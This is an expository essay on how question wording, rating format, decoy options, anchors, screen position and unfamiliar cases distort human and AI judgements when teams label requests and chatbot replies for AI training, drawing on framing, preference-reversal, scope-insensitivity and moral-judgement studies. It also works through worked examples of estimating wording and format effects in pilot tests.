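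Raters who judge requests to an AI system are often closer to the surgeon's patient than to these gamblers, because a request's wording is evidence about who is asking and why. "How do I get back into my phone?" and "How do I get into a locked phone?" may call for the same technical answer, but a rater could fairly consider the second more suspicious. A rewording test therefore has to use versions that suggest the same things about the user.

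### How well the findings replicate

The disease problem has replicated well, although the effect is smaller than in 1981. The Many Labs project, which pooled the results of every participating laboratory whatever they found, measured an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. A later survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size. Kühberger translates an effect of this size into a shift of 28 percentage points, from 36 to 64 per cent, compared with 50 points in the original experiment.

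An earlier analysis of more than 40 studies that used similar problems found a 22-point difference, with 63 per cent choosing the certain gain and 41 per cent the certain loss. Another team varied the subject (human lives, money, animals or crops), the amounts, the odds and the layout, and found an average shift of 26 points. The effect isn't limited to one story about a disease, though its size varies with the task. Kühberger reports averages from 0.16 to 0.91 standard deviations across different kinds of study.

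In 2020 an international team repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 prospect theory paper, putting them to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The questions were about gambles for money and did not include the disease problem. Prospect theory predicts how answers will differ between particular questions, and 12 of the 13 predicted differences appeared in the combined data, though most effects were smaller than in 1979.

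The exception was a pair of questions meant to show that people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. People split almost evenly on both, so they had no preference to reverse. Other tests of the same reversal succeeded in most countries but not all, and it was the least reliable effect the team examined. Prospect theory relies on this reversal to explain the disease problem, so the gambling study supports the theory in general more strongly than it supports that explanation. Replications of the disease problem show that the framing effect is real, but they don't show why it happens, because all three explanations predict it.

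Gain and loss wording has had much weaker effects in health messages. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety with little-to-no concomitant benefits* (Dorison, Coles and colleagues, 2022) tested this wording on 15,929 people in 84 countries during 2020. Everyone read the same four recommendations, such as wearing a mask and staying at home. Some read that following them would protect themselves and others, and the rest read that failing to follow them would endanger themselves and others. Each message had three versions so that the result would not depend on one phrase.

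The loss wording raised people's intention to follow the advice by only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Intentions already averaged 6.47, so they had little room to rise, but support for government measures and interest in further information also barely changed, and both had room to. The loss wording did raise anxiety, which averaged 2.58 on a five-point scale after the loss message and 2.30 after the gain message, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

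Unlike the disease problem, these messages describe the consequences of two different actions, following the advice and ignoring it, and they concern a subject most people already had firm views on. Dorison and colleagues suggest testing issues people have not yet formed opinions on. Raters of AI outputs often face such issues, so the small effects on intentions are only limited reassurance.

The effect of wording also depends on what people are asked to report. Kühberger cites an analysis of food labels in which positive wording raised attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but intentions by only 0.05. A score for a chatbot's reply is closer to an attitude than to an intention, so it may be among the measures more sensitive to wording.

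### Reworded harm prompts in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for wording effects in PluriHarms, the second data set in their study, where harm scores run from 0 to 100. As with PRISM, they searched for similar prompts scored by the same people, and found seven pairs, each rated by up to 100 people. They judged three pairs equivalent.

| Pair | Mean score, first version | Mean score, second version | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
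|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Overall, 16.7 per cent of the 281 comparisons differed by more than 30 points. That figure depends heavily on the choice of pairs. Without the pair about where a bank's executives went to college, a question almost nobody sees as harmful, the rate is 23 per cent.

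The other two pairs have similar values in the last column, but they pose different problems for a team that averages its ratings. In the app pair, individual scores changed a lot in both directions, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the mean was only 1.1 points higher. In the reactor pair, the second version scored 14.9 points lower on average. Random variation should mostly cancel out across 91 people, so something about the second version probably made it seem less harmful.

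Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that raters were responding to surface wording, but the 16.7 per cent also includes the raters' ordinary inconsistency. Nobody in PluriHarms scored exactly the same request twice, so we don't know how many scores would have differed by more than 30 points without any rewording.

We can also question whether the pairs were equivalent. In the reactor pair, which one rater scored 100 and 0, the first request asks for steps to override the boron controls and ignore the alarms. The second asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The second sounds more like an engineer's question, which could explain its lower scores. But someone who knows about reactors might consider suppressing the automatic shutdown worse than ignoring an alarm.

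The two app requests differ more clearly. In the first, the user asks how a security researcher would look for weaknesses "without exploiting them". In the second, the user claims to be studying penetration testing and wants "the detailed steps". Elsewhere in their analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues decided that a request about self-injury should score lower if the user says they want to avoid the risks. By that rule, the words "without exploiting them" should lower the first app request's score too. The researchers acknowledge that people could disagree with their judgements about the pairs.

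PluriHarms also includes a small survey of 15 people, using two pairs of reworded requests. The shift in scores was statistically significant for only one pair. The average shift was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the reported finding that only about 13 per cent of participants, or two people, changed any score by 15 points or more. PluriHarms gives teams good reason to test their own wording, but they can't use it to predict how large the effect will be.

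### A rewording test with a repeat baseline

Suppose the team labelling 10,000 requests as harmful or harmless now wants to test its wording. In the second round of the pilot, it shows raters some requests unchanged and others reworded, choosing at random which to reword. Raters see the "kill" version first for half of the reworded requests and the "stop" version first for the other half. Otherwise, raters who became more lenient between rounds would appear to be reacting to the new words.

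Raters change 20 per cent of their labels when the wording stays the same and 28 per cent when it changes. They label 19 per cent of the reworded requests harmful in the "kill" version and harmless in the "stop" version, and 9 per cent harmless in the "kill" version and harmful in the "stop" version.

Subtracting 20 from 28 gives 8 per cent, which underestimates how many requests the wording affected, because random slips can also hide a real change. A rater whose opinion changes with the wording may slip on one of the two labels and so give the same label twice.

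The direction of the changes is a better starting point. If slips are equally likely in both directions, repetition should move about 10 per cent of labels each way, leaving the share of harmful labels unchanged. Rewording moves 19 per cent of labels out of the harmful category and 9 per cent into it, so the share falls by 10 points, for example from 40 to 30 per cent.

To estimate how many settled answers changed, assume that the rewording turns the rater's answer from harmful to harmless on a share *w* of requests and has no effect on the rest. Assume also that raters still slip on 11.3 per cent of single labels, the rate that follows from 20 per cent disagreement on repetition. The two labels then differ on 80 per cent of the requests affected by wording and 20 per cent of the others:

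P(labels differ) = 0.80w + 0.20(1 − w)

Setting this to 0.28 gives *w* = 0.133, so the wording changes the settled answer on about 13 per cent of requests. The same assumptions predict that 19 per cent of labels move towards harmless and 9 per cent towards harmful, which matches the pilot. Because of slips, the 13-point change in settled answers appears as a net shift of 10 points in the labels.

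If three raters with the same settled answers vote on each version, fewer slips hide the effect and the shift in labels grows to about 12 points. If the 28 per cent had instead split evenly, with 14 per cent moving each way, the overall share of harmful labels would have stayed the same, as the mean nearly did for the app requests in PluriHarms. The new wording would still have changed the verdict on some individual requests.

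The pilot has to be large enough to distinguish a 19–9 split from chance. With 100 reworded requests, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 10-point shift is also about 10 points. With 400, it is about 5. Labels from the same rater are not fully independent, so the team should use many raters and allow for a somewhat wider margin. It should also write several rewordings of each request, since a single substitute may have an odd connotation.

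The team still has to show that the versions are equivalent. It can ask people who haven't seen the labels to read each pair and say whether the two users want the same thing and whether one seems more likely to misuse the answer. Pairs that fail this check don't belong in the test. If the raters later see both versions together and agree that they are equivalent, they can choose which of their two labels to keep.

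A few pairs should differ in substance, because a rater who labels everything harmful would pass any rewording test. Ghafouri and colleagues included four such pairs. In 8 per cent of comparisons, the rater scored the request that the researchers considered worse more than 15 points lower than the other. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The rater may have misread a request or misunderstood the scale, and a team should rule out both before attributing such a reversal to wording.

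The team can reword its own question as well as the requests. A rater who answers "yes" to "Is this request harmful?" should normally answer "no" to "Is this request safe to answer?" If the question's wording changes raters' judgements, it would affect every label in the project, whereas a problem with the word "kill" affects only the requests that contain it.

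## Checking whether the format or the alternatives change the answer

After fixing the wording, a team must still decide whether to ask for a score, a choice or a ranking, and what else to show on the screen. The team can ask the same people about the same items in two formats and compare the results. This tests procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking give the same order. Psychologists ran early versions of this test with gambles, because someone who would rather play one of two bets should also put a higher price on that bet.

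### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as this one.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The 173 students first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

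Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the long shot, then prices the safe bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $7.50. Her prices mean that she considers playing the long shot as good as having $7.50, and playing the safe bet only as good as having $3.90, so she should have chosen the long shot.

Most students contradicted themselves in this way. They chose the safe bet in 51 per cent of pairs, and in 83 per cent of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6 per cent of the time.

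Random slips can't explain such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic modelled students who each had one true order of preference but sometimes reported the opposite, with separate slip rates for choices and prices. No combination of rates fitted the data, and in the version that came closest, the two kinds of reversal would have been equally common.

They suggested instead that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. This barely raises the price of a 99 per cent chance of $4, but it greatly raises the price of a 33 per cent chance of $16. On average, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payoff and the safe bets 7 cents below. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs, the size of the prizes affected only prices, and the size of the possible losses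 affected only choices. People in that experiment named the most they would pay for a bet instead of a selling price. They did not overprice the long shots, and their prices contradicted only 51 per cent of their choices of the safe bet.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation too. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times, and they were reminded of their earlier answers before the third. Eleven still reversed. The experimenter then challenged these 11 on their answers, which would have let him take their money. He could sell our student the long shot for $7.50, swap it for the safe bet she preferred, and buy that back for $3.90, leaving her $3.60 poorer with no bet to play. Six of the 11 changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this trick, and two refused to change any. The experimenter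 pressed harder the longer they held out, so some may have given in without changing their minds.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, at least as a problem for economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible explanations, such as weak incentives and confusion about the task, and designed experiments to remove them, but the reversals persisted. In their first experiment, people who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time when their pay was fixed, and 70 per cent of the time when it depended on their answers. The increase doesn't prove that incentives made people less consistent, because these percentages cover only choices of the safe bet, and incentives may have changed who chose it. But the result made it unlikely that paying people to concentrate would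 solve the problem.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino customers in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). Collins and James (2015) note that James Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals in 1996 by using repeated auctions, in which people could see the consequences of their prices. Raters of chatbot replies rarely get such feedback.

Changing the format may also change how people combine information. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that under some conditions, people rated a gamble's attractiveness as if they were adding its probability and its prize, but priced it as if they were multiplying the two. Suppose a safe bet scores 0.95 for probability and 0.2 for prize, and a long shot scores 0.4 and 0.6. Adding gives 1.15 for the safe bet and 1.0 for the long shot, so the safe bet ranks first. Multiplying gives 0.19 and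 0.24, so the long shot ranks first. Similarly, a rater who adds accuracy and clarity could rank two replies differently from a rater who gives an inaccurate reply a low score however clear it is. The same rater could also use one method in one format and the other in another.

### One reply at a time or two side by side

People's ranking of two items can change, even when they answer on the same scale, depending on whether they see the items separately or together. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces.

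| Who saw what | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Each group saw one set | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| One group saw both sets | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Hsee explained the reversal with the *evaluability hypothesis*, the hypothesis that people who judge an item on its own rely on the features they can easily recognise as good or bad, even if other features matter more. Few students know whether 31 pieces is a lot for a dinner set, but anyone can tell that broken saucers are bad. Students who see both sets can compare them and easily notice the seven extra pieces.

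As Hsee points out, nobody in the separate groups knowingly preferred the worse set. The people who saw the set with broken saucers may even have had a reason to pay less, since the damage could suggest that the other pieces were of poor quality. Still, the worse set got the higher average price, so a team comparing the averages would have wrongly concluded that it was the better one.

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment as part of a study of 403 people. People who saw one set again paid more for the smaller one, by 0.76 standard deviations compared with 0.97 in the original. But when people saw both sets, the larger one's advantage was 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 in the original, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that people make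 this mistake when they see one set is therefore stronger than the evidence that seeing both sets corrects it.

Raters can easily judge the tone, grammar and layout of a chatbot reply on its own. Completeness is harder to judge, because a list of six side effects looks fine until another reply lists nine. Side-by-side comparison should help raters notice what is missing, but not necessarily what is inaccurate, since both replies can contain the same error. The dinnerware result also shouldn't lead a team to excuse bad sentences in a longer reply, because a user may believe a false statement, whereas a customer can throw away a broken saucer.

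Side-by-side comparison has a disadvantage too, because users normally read only one reply. Hsee gives the example of a novelist who asks a critic to choose between two versions of a book. The critic may choose the version that looks better in comparison, even though readers, who will see only one, would have enjoyed the other more. Later experiments by Hsee and Jiao Zhang suggested that people who compare options overestimate how much a difference in quantity will matter to someone who experiences only one. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues tested this again in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. In their first study, people who saw several outcomes together overestimated the difference in happiness between selling, for instance, 80 and 160 copies of a book. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the overall result as mixed.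 If the effect carries over to chatbots, raters who see two replies together may care more about the number of suggestions in each than a user would.

### Adding an option that almost nobody chooses

When raters see more than two items, the extra ones can also affect how they choose between the first two. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices between products described by two numbers. One beer, for example, cost 80 cents less than another but scored 20 points lower for quality. The researchers then added a *decoy*, an option worse than one of the originals but not clearly worse than the other, such as a third beer at the low price with even lower quality. Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding one made the product it resembled more popular. When there was no decoy, 44 per cent of students chose a certain car,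 compared with 66 per cent of a matched group who also saw a decoy.

The effect was much smaller when the same students chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of them answered again without the decoys. They chose the favoured products 56 per cent of the time with decoys and 53 per cent without. Huber and colleagues suspected that students had remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would make a real effect look smaller.

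The car result is impossible under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to longer lists:

P(A chosen from a list) = exp(rA) / (sum of exp(r) for everything on the list)

With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With more, the odds of choosing A over B are still exp(rA − rB), whatever else is on the list. Economists call this property the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. A new option can reduce the share of people choosing A or B but cannot increase it. The car's original 44 per cent puts its score 0.24 below its rival's. With the decoy, the car got 66 per cent, which puts its score about 0.66 above the rival's if nearly everyone else chose the rival. Neither car had changed, but no fixed pair of scores fits both results.

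Near-duplicates break the rule in the opposite direction. Suppose people split evenly between replies A and B, and the team then adds a copy of B with a few words changed. The formula gives each of the three replies a third of the choices, but the half who chose A would probably still choose it, and the two versions of B would share the other half.

Reward-model training often relies on this independence. InstructGPT's developers, for instance, split each contractor's ranking into pairs and trained on them as Bradley–Terry comparisons, which treats each pair as if the rater had seen only those two replies. If a poor imitation of reply A made A look better to the rater, A's score includes that boost.

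Decoys may matter less for chatbot replies than for products described by numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies with options that people could taste, see or recognise, including drinks, photographs of hotel rooms, films and fruit. The decoy raised the share of the option it resembled in only three studies, by at most five percentage points, and lowered it in 14. Part of that fall is due to people choosing the decoy itself. But adding a diluted grape drink reduced the normal grape drink's share from 53 to 39 per cent, even though only 6 per cent chose the diluted one.

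Frederick and colleagues then varied only how they presented the odds of a gamble. When they printed the probabilities as numbers, adding a decoy raised the share of people choosing the riskier gamble from 14 to 28 per cent. When they showed the same probabilities as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 24 to 26 per cent. In a second experiment, it rose from 21 to 37 per cent with numbers and from 34 to 35 per cent with wheels. People almost never chose the decoy in either format, so they seem to have noticed that it was worse. Numbers probably make it easier to see exactly how the decoy is worse than one option but not the other.

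Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, objects that nobody should expect a decoy to work when people have stronger reasons for choosing or are unlikely to notice which option beats it. He maintains that the effect is common when price is one of the features. Rath et al., in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, describe a 2021 experiment by Trendl and colleagues that used films, met the conditions set by the effect's defenders, and found an effect of zero. Rath et al. suggest that the decoys in such experiments may not really have been worse than exactly one of the options. That is possible, but if researchers struggle to build such a relation on purpose, a team can't count on its raters seeing one between chatbot replies. I would be more careful with an interface that prints numerical subscores beside each reply, because it recreates the conditions in which decoys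 work best.

### Anchors and earlier items

An irrelevant number can change people's judgements too. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy items such as wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the upper half offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than those in the lower half, depending on the item. Yet almost all the students offered more for the better of two wines. The paper calls this *coherent arbitrariness*, because the prices started from an arbitrary level but differed from one another in a sensible way.

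Later tests found much less arbitrariness. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that the same procedure had very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a payment for listening to an unpleasant sound, and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

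Anchoring is much stronger in estimates of facts. The Many Labs project told some people that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away. The second group gave far higher estimates. Unlike a social security number, these anchors contain true information about the answer, and people may reasonably assume someone chose them for a reason. A score suggested by an AI system is closer to this kind of anchor. A rater who sees "suggested score: 80" before reading a reply has some reason to trust it, so the team can't treat the rater's score of 75 as an independent check. It is safer to collect the rater's score before showing the suggestion.

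The other items in a batch can shift scores without any visible anchor, much as warm water feels cooler to someone who has just touched hot water. If raters spread their scores over the range of quality they see, they will give a reply of quality 50 a score of 25 out of 100 in a batch that runs from 40 to 80, but 80 in a batch that runs from 10 to 60, even if they judge both batches carefully.

Mellers and colleagues varied the mix of gambles in this way, which changed the numbers people gave but had little effect on how the gambles ranked. Scores from one batch can therefore give a usable ranking even when their absolute values mean little. To compare batches, a team can include the same few replies in each and check whether their scores change. It should also shuffle the replies so that the same one doesn't always follow the worst one.

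### Ratings, rankings and layout in AI feedback

Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover compared the two main formats for AI feedback in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). Annotators either scored single replies from 1 to 7 or chose between two replies. The ranking implied by the scores disagreed with the direct choices about 60 per cent of the time, for both human annotators and AI judges. Human annotators gave denser replies higher scores when rating them one at a time, but favoured accuracy when comparing two.

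Sixty per cent is not necessarily worse than chance, because a seven-point scale produces many ties. If both replies score 5 and the annotator then chooses A, the two records differ without contradicting each other. The results for models trained on each kind of data are clearer evidence that format matters. The model trained on choices did better than the one trained on scores when evaluators made choices, but not when they gave scores. Changing the evaluation format alone could therefore have changed which training method appeared better. The AI systems in this study are now several generations old, so its results for AI judges are out of date. Its results for people are less likely to be, though today's replies are longer and harder to tell apart.

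Length affects raters in both formats. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji found that human and AI judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A preference for longer replies is not always a bias, because they may contain more useful advice. A team can test whether raters reward length itself by padding a reply with sentences that independent readers agree add nothing, then checking whether raters prefer the padded version.

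Position on the screen is easier to test because swapping two replies changes nothing else. The best-known examples come from early AI judges. In 2023, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues showed that, with ChatGPT as the judge, a much weaker model could beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions if the researchers ordered the replies to favour the weaker model. That figure comes from deliberately manipulating an old model and doesn't measure how human raters behave, but the same test works for people.

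Suppose raters choose the reply on the left 60 per cent of the time when the two are equally good. In a Bradley–Terry model, being on the left then adds about 0.4 points to a reply's score. A reply that is one point better should win 73 per cent of comparisons, but with this bias it wins 80 per cent on the left and 64 per cent on the right. If the team puts it on each side half the time, it wins 72 per cent overall, which is almost correct. But if the new model's replies always appear on the left, they all get the extra 0.4 points, and adding raters only makes the wrong result look more certain. The same applies to public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes.

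Randomizing the order within each pair keeps position from biasing the averages, but individual labels can still depend on the order, and each pair enters the training data with only one winner. The team should therefore show at least some pairs in both orders and count how often the choice changes. As with rewording, it should also repeat some pairs in the same order to learn how often the choice changes anyway.

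In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues tried to design the interface so that people's choices would fit the formula the learning algorithm assumes. They showed people the quantities the formula uses, trained them to follow it, or changed the question. All three had significant effects. This could make the learned reward more accurate if people already know what they want and the interface only helps them express it. But if people form a preference while answering, the interface may help create the preference it is meant to measure. Either could improve the fit to the formula, so a better fit doesn't show which happened.

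*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, a 2025 study by Tuhina Tripathi, Manya Wadhwa and colleagues, found that AI judges were easier to mislead when they compared two replies than when they scored each one separately. Adding features that appealed to the judge without improving the reply changed pairwise preferences in about 35 per cent of cases and absolute scores in only 9 per cent. Side-by-side comparison exposes irrelevant differences as well as the small differences in quality it is meant to reveal. People may not show the same gap. Wu's 2026 swap experiment suggests keeping both replies and their labels visible when asking human raters to explain a choice.

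### Choosing between scores, pairs and longer lists

Before choosing a format, a team can measure how much the format affects answers on its own task. Suppose raters score replies one at a time and, two weeks later, choose between pairs of the same replies. Suppose also that, excluding ties, the scores and choices favour the same reply in 60 per cent of pairs. To interpret that figure, the team also needs to repeat each format. Say repeated choices agree in 80 per cent of pairs, and repeated scores put the replies in the same order in 70 per cent.

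With the same assumptions about slips as before, 11.3 per cent of choices and 18.4 per cent of score orders are slips. If format made no difference, a choice would match a score order when neither was a slip or both were:

P(same order) = 0.887 × 0.816 + 0.113 × 0.184 = 0.745

Slips alone should therefore make the formats disagree on about 25 per cent of pairs, well below the observed 40 per cent. If a change of format reverses the rater's settled order on a share *w* of pairs, the formats agree at a rate of 0.745(1 − *w*) + 0.255*w*. Setting this to the observed 0.60 gives *w* = 0.30, so the change reverses the settled order on about 30 per cent of pairs. The team can then look at those pairs to see whether, for example, the longer reply tends to win in one format and lose in the other.

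The right format depends on what the team needs to know, so the result doesn't show which one to use. To decide whether a chatbot should refuse a request, the team needs a score or a yes-or-no label, because knowing that one request is worse than another doesn't settle whether either is acceptable. It may need to show raters pairs of replies when choosing between two versions of a model that are close in quality, because raters who see one reply at a time can miss small differences.

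Scores hide differences in how people use the scale. One rater's 70 may be another's 50, and both raters' scores may drift with the quality of the batch. A score also looks like an absolute measure even when the rater only meant "better than the last one". Pairwise comparisons avoid the scale but don't record overall quality, so a choice between two dangerous replies looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones. A "both bad" option keeps that information, provided the team doesn't discard it before training.

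Ranking longer lists saves reading time, since a ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons. But those comparisons aren't independent, because they all come from a single ranking. An ordering of nine replies carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no choices could carry. Raters may also think hard about the best and worst replies and place the middle ones almost at random, yet every pair counts equally in the data.

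Scores and rankings also can't record circular preferences, where a rater prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the rater has to put the three replies in order. Only comparisons of separate pairs can reveal these preferences. A team that mainly uses scores or rankings can find out how often they occur by having the same raters compare a small number of separate pairs, including all three pairs from some sets of three replies.

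## Testing judgement on unfamiliar cases

Raters can pass every test so far and still do badly on a case unlike any they have seen. Such a case changes the facts, so the team has to work out how much the answer should change. Economists faced this problem when they asked the public to put a price on wildlife.

### Paying to save 2,000 birds or 200,000

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, economists argued over what the damage was worth to people who would never visit the coast. The usual tool is *contingent valuation*, a survey that asks people how much they would pay to protect something nobody sells. Exxon funded a test of the method, in which Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992).

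The shoppers read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil and that wire nets over the ponds would save them. They then wrote down how much their household would pay for the nets. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in the number of deaths the nets would prevent each year.

| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Median offer | Average offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
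| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Offers varied so much from person to person that the 95 per cent margin of error on the $8 difference between the smallest and largest programmes is about $29. People might therefore really be willing to pay up to $37 more for the largest one, but nothing like 100 times as much. We can put a number on this with the *scope elasticity*, e:

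offer for large programme / offer for small programme = (birds in large programme / birds in small programme)^e

An elasticity of 1 means offers rise in proportion to the number of birds, and 0 means they don't rise. Here the offers rose by a factor of 1.1 while the number of birds rose by a factor of 100, which gives an elasticity of 0.02. An extra $37 would bring it only to 0.08.

The result suited Exxon, which expected a claim for this kind of damage. William Desvousges later wrote that he had thought the survey would pass such a simple test. His colleague Kevin Boyle also later wrote that the company put no pressure on the team. In a second experiment, people likewise offered no more to reduce the effects of all oil spills than to reduce the effects of small ones.

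The shoppers had probably never priced a wild duck before. About 17 per cent gave no figure, and the team left them out of the analysis, although "I don't know" may have been the most accurate answer. Knowing about ducks didn't obviously help, perhaps because even waterfowl hunters have no experience of buying conservation by the bird. In the team's statistical models, hunters offered more than other people, but the extra didn't rise consistently with the number of birds. It was about $112 for 2,000 birds, $42 for 20,000 and $67 for 200,000.

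Many respondents may have answered an easier question, such as how much they would give to a good cause involving birds, and the number in the questionnaire has little effect on the answer to that question.

### What better surveys found

Specialists in contingent valuation accept that surveys can produce results like this. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the economist Richard Carson argues that the dispute is over whether such results hold generally. Two large surveys from the 1990s, which used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids, clearly found that people would pay more for a larger amount of the good being valued.

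The survey also gave shoppers a harder task than buying something in a market. In a foreword to the second edition of the bird study, Boyle points out that people in a market can see the alternatives, whereas each respondent saw only one number. As with Hsee's dinnerware, it is hard to tell whether 20,000 birds is a lot without something to compare it with. Boyle cites a study in which people who chose between several levels of protection responded more to quantity than people in an ordinary survey. He also cites evidence that such choices may overstate what people would really pay by more than an ordinary survey does.

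Newer surveys still give mixed results. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes. They called their first result ambiguous because only a comparison involving the very large spill showed a statistically significant difference.

People may offer more for a larger quantity, but not enough more. Burrows, in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay … pass the scope test with adequacy?*, treats the size of the increase as a separate test. With an elasticity of 0.3, for example, people would offer four times as much for 100 times as many birds. That would pass a test of whether offers rise at all, but economists have no agreed standard for whether a fourfold rise is enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, dispute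 one proposed standard, and nearly all past studies lack the data to apply it. A less-than-proportional rise can be sensible, since a household has a limited budget and may care less about each additional bird.

Harm scales have a maximum score, so a rater who gives 90 out of 100 to a request for help poisoning one person can't give a hundred times as much to a request for help poisoning a reservoir. If the second request gets 95, the two are in the right order, which is enough for a team that trains only on the order. But a team that averages the scores, or treats 95 as only slightly worse than 90, will badly underestimate the difference in harm. A team can test for this by changing only the number of people at risk, and showing some raters one version and others several versions together.

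### Moral dilemmas in a different order

Everyone at least agrees that saving more birds is better. Moral dilemmas often lack even that agreement, but researchers can still check whether people's answers depend on something irrelevant, such as which case comes first.

The standard example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, and philosophers have proposed principles to explain the difference. One is the *doctrine of double effect*, roughly the view that causing a death can be permissible as a side effect of doing good but not as the means.

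In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that changing the order of moral cases shifted trained moral philosophers' judgements about as much as it shifted those of two comparison groups of non-philosophers. The cases concerned double effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck, where two people behave equally badly but only one of them happens to cause harm.

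An order effect isn't always a mistake. Someone who has just rejected pushing the man may notice for the first time that diverting the trolley also kills someone, and so judge it more harshly. But the order also made a substantial difference to which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. That effect is much harder to defend, because by then they had all seen the same cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, then looked for conditions that would reduce the effects. They used the trolley problem again, along with a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other variants of the case and other ways of describing it. The delay didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers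 who claimed expertise on the issues being tested. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings.

These studies show that having met a case many times is not enough to make a judgement stable, since moral philosophers know trolley cases about as well as anything in their subject. The studies leave open whether philosophers reason better than other people. Writing a 30-page argument and having colleagues look for flaws in it may correct a first impression that a short pause does not.

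### Human extinction

Human extinction is unfamiliar in a stronger sense, because nobody can have experienced it. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would prevent all future generations from existing.

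If we count only immediate deaths, the first difference is 99 times as large as the second. If we also count the people who would have lived later, the second can easily be larger. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to count those future people.

For *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States how they judged human extinction. In one survey of 183 Americans, according to a British Psychological Society digest, almost 80 per cent thought extinction would be bad. The researchers then gave 1,251 Britons one of five versions of Parfit's thought experiment. Without further prompting, most did not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe humanity could recover from.

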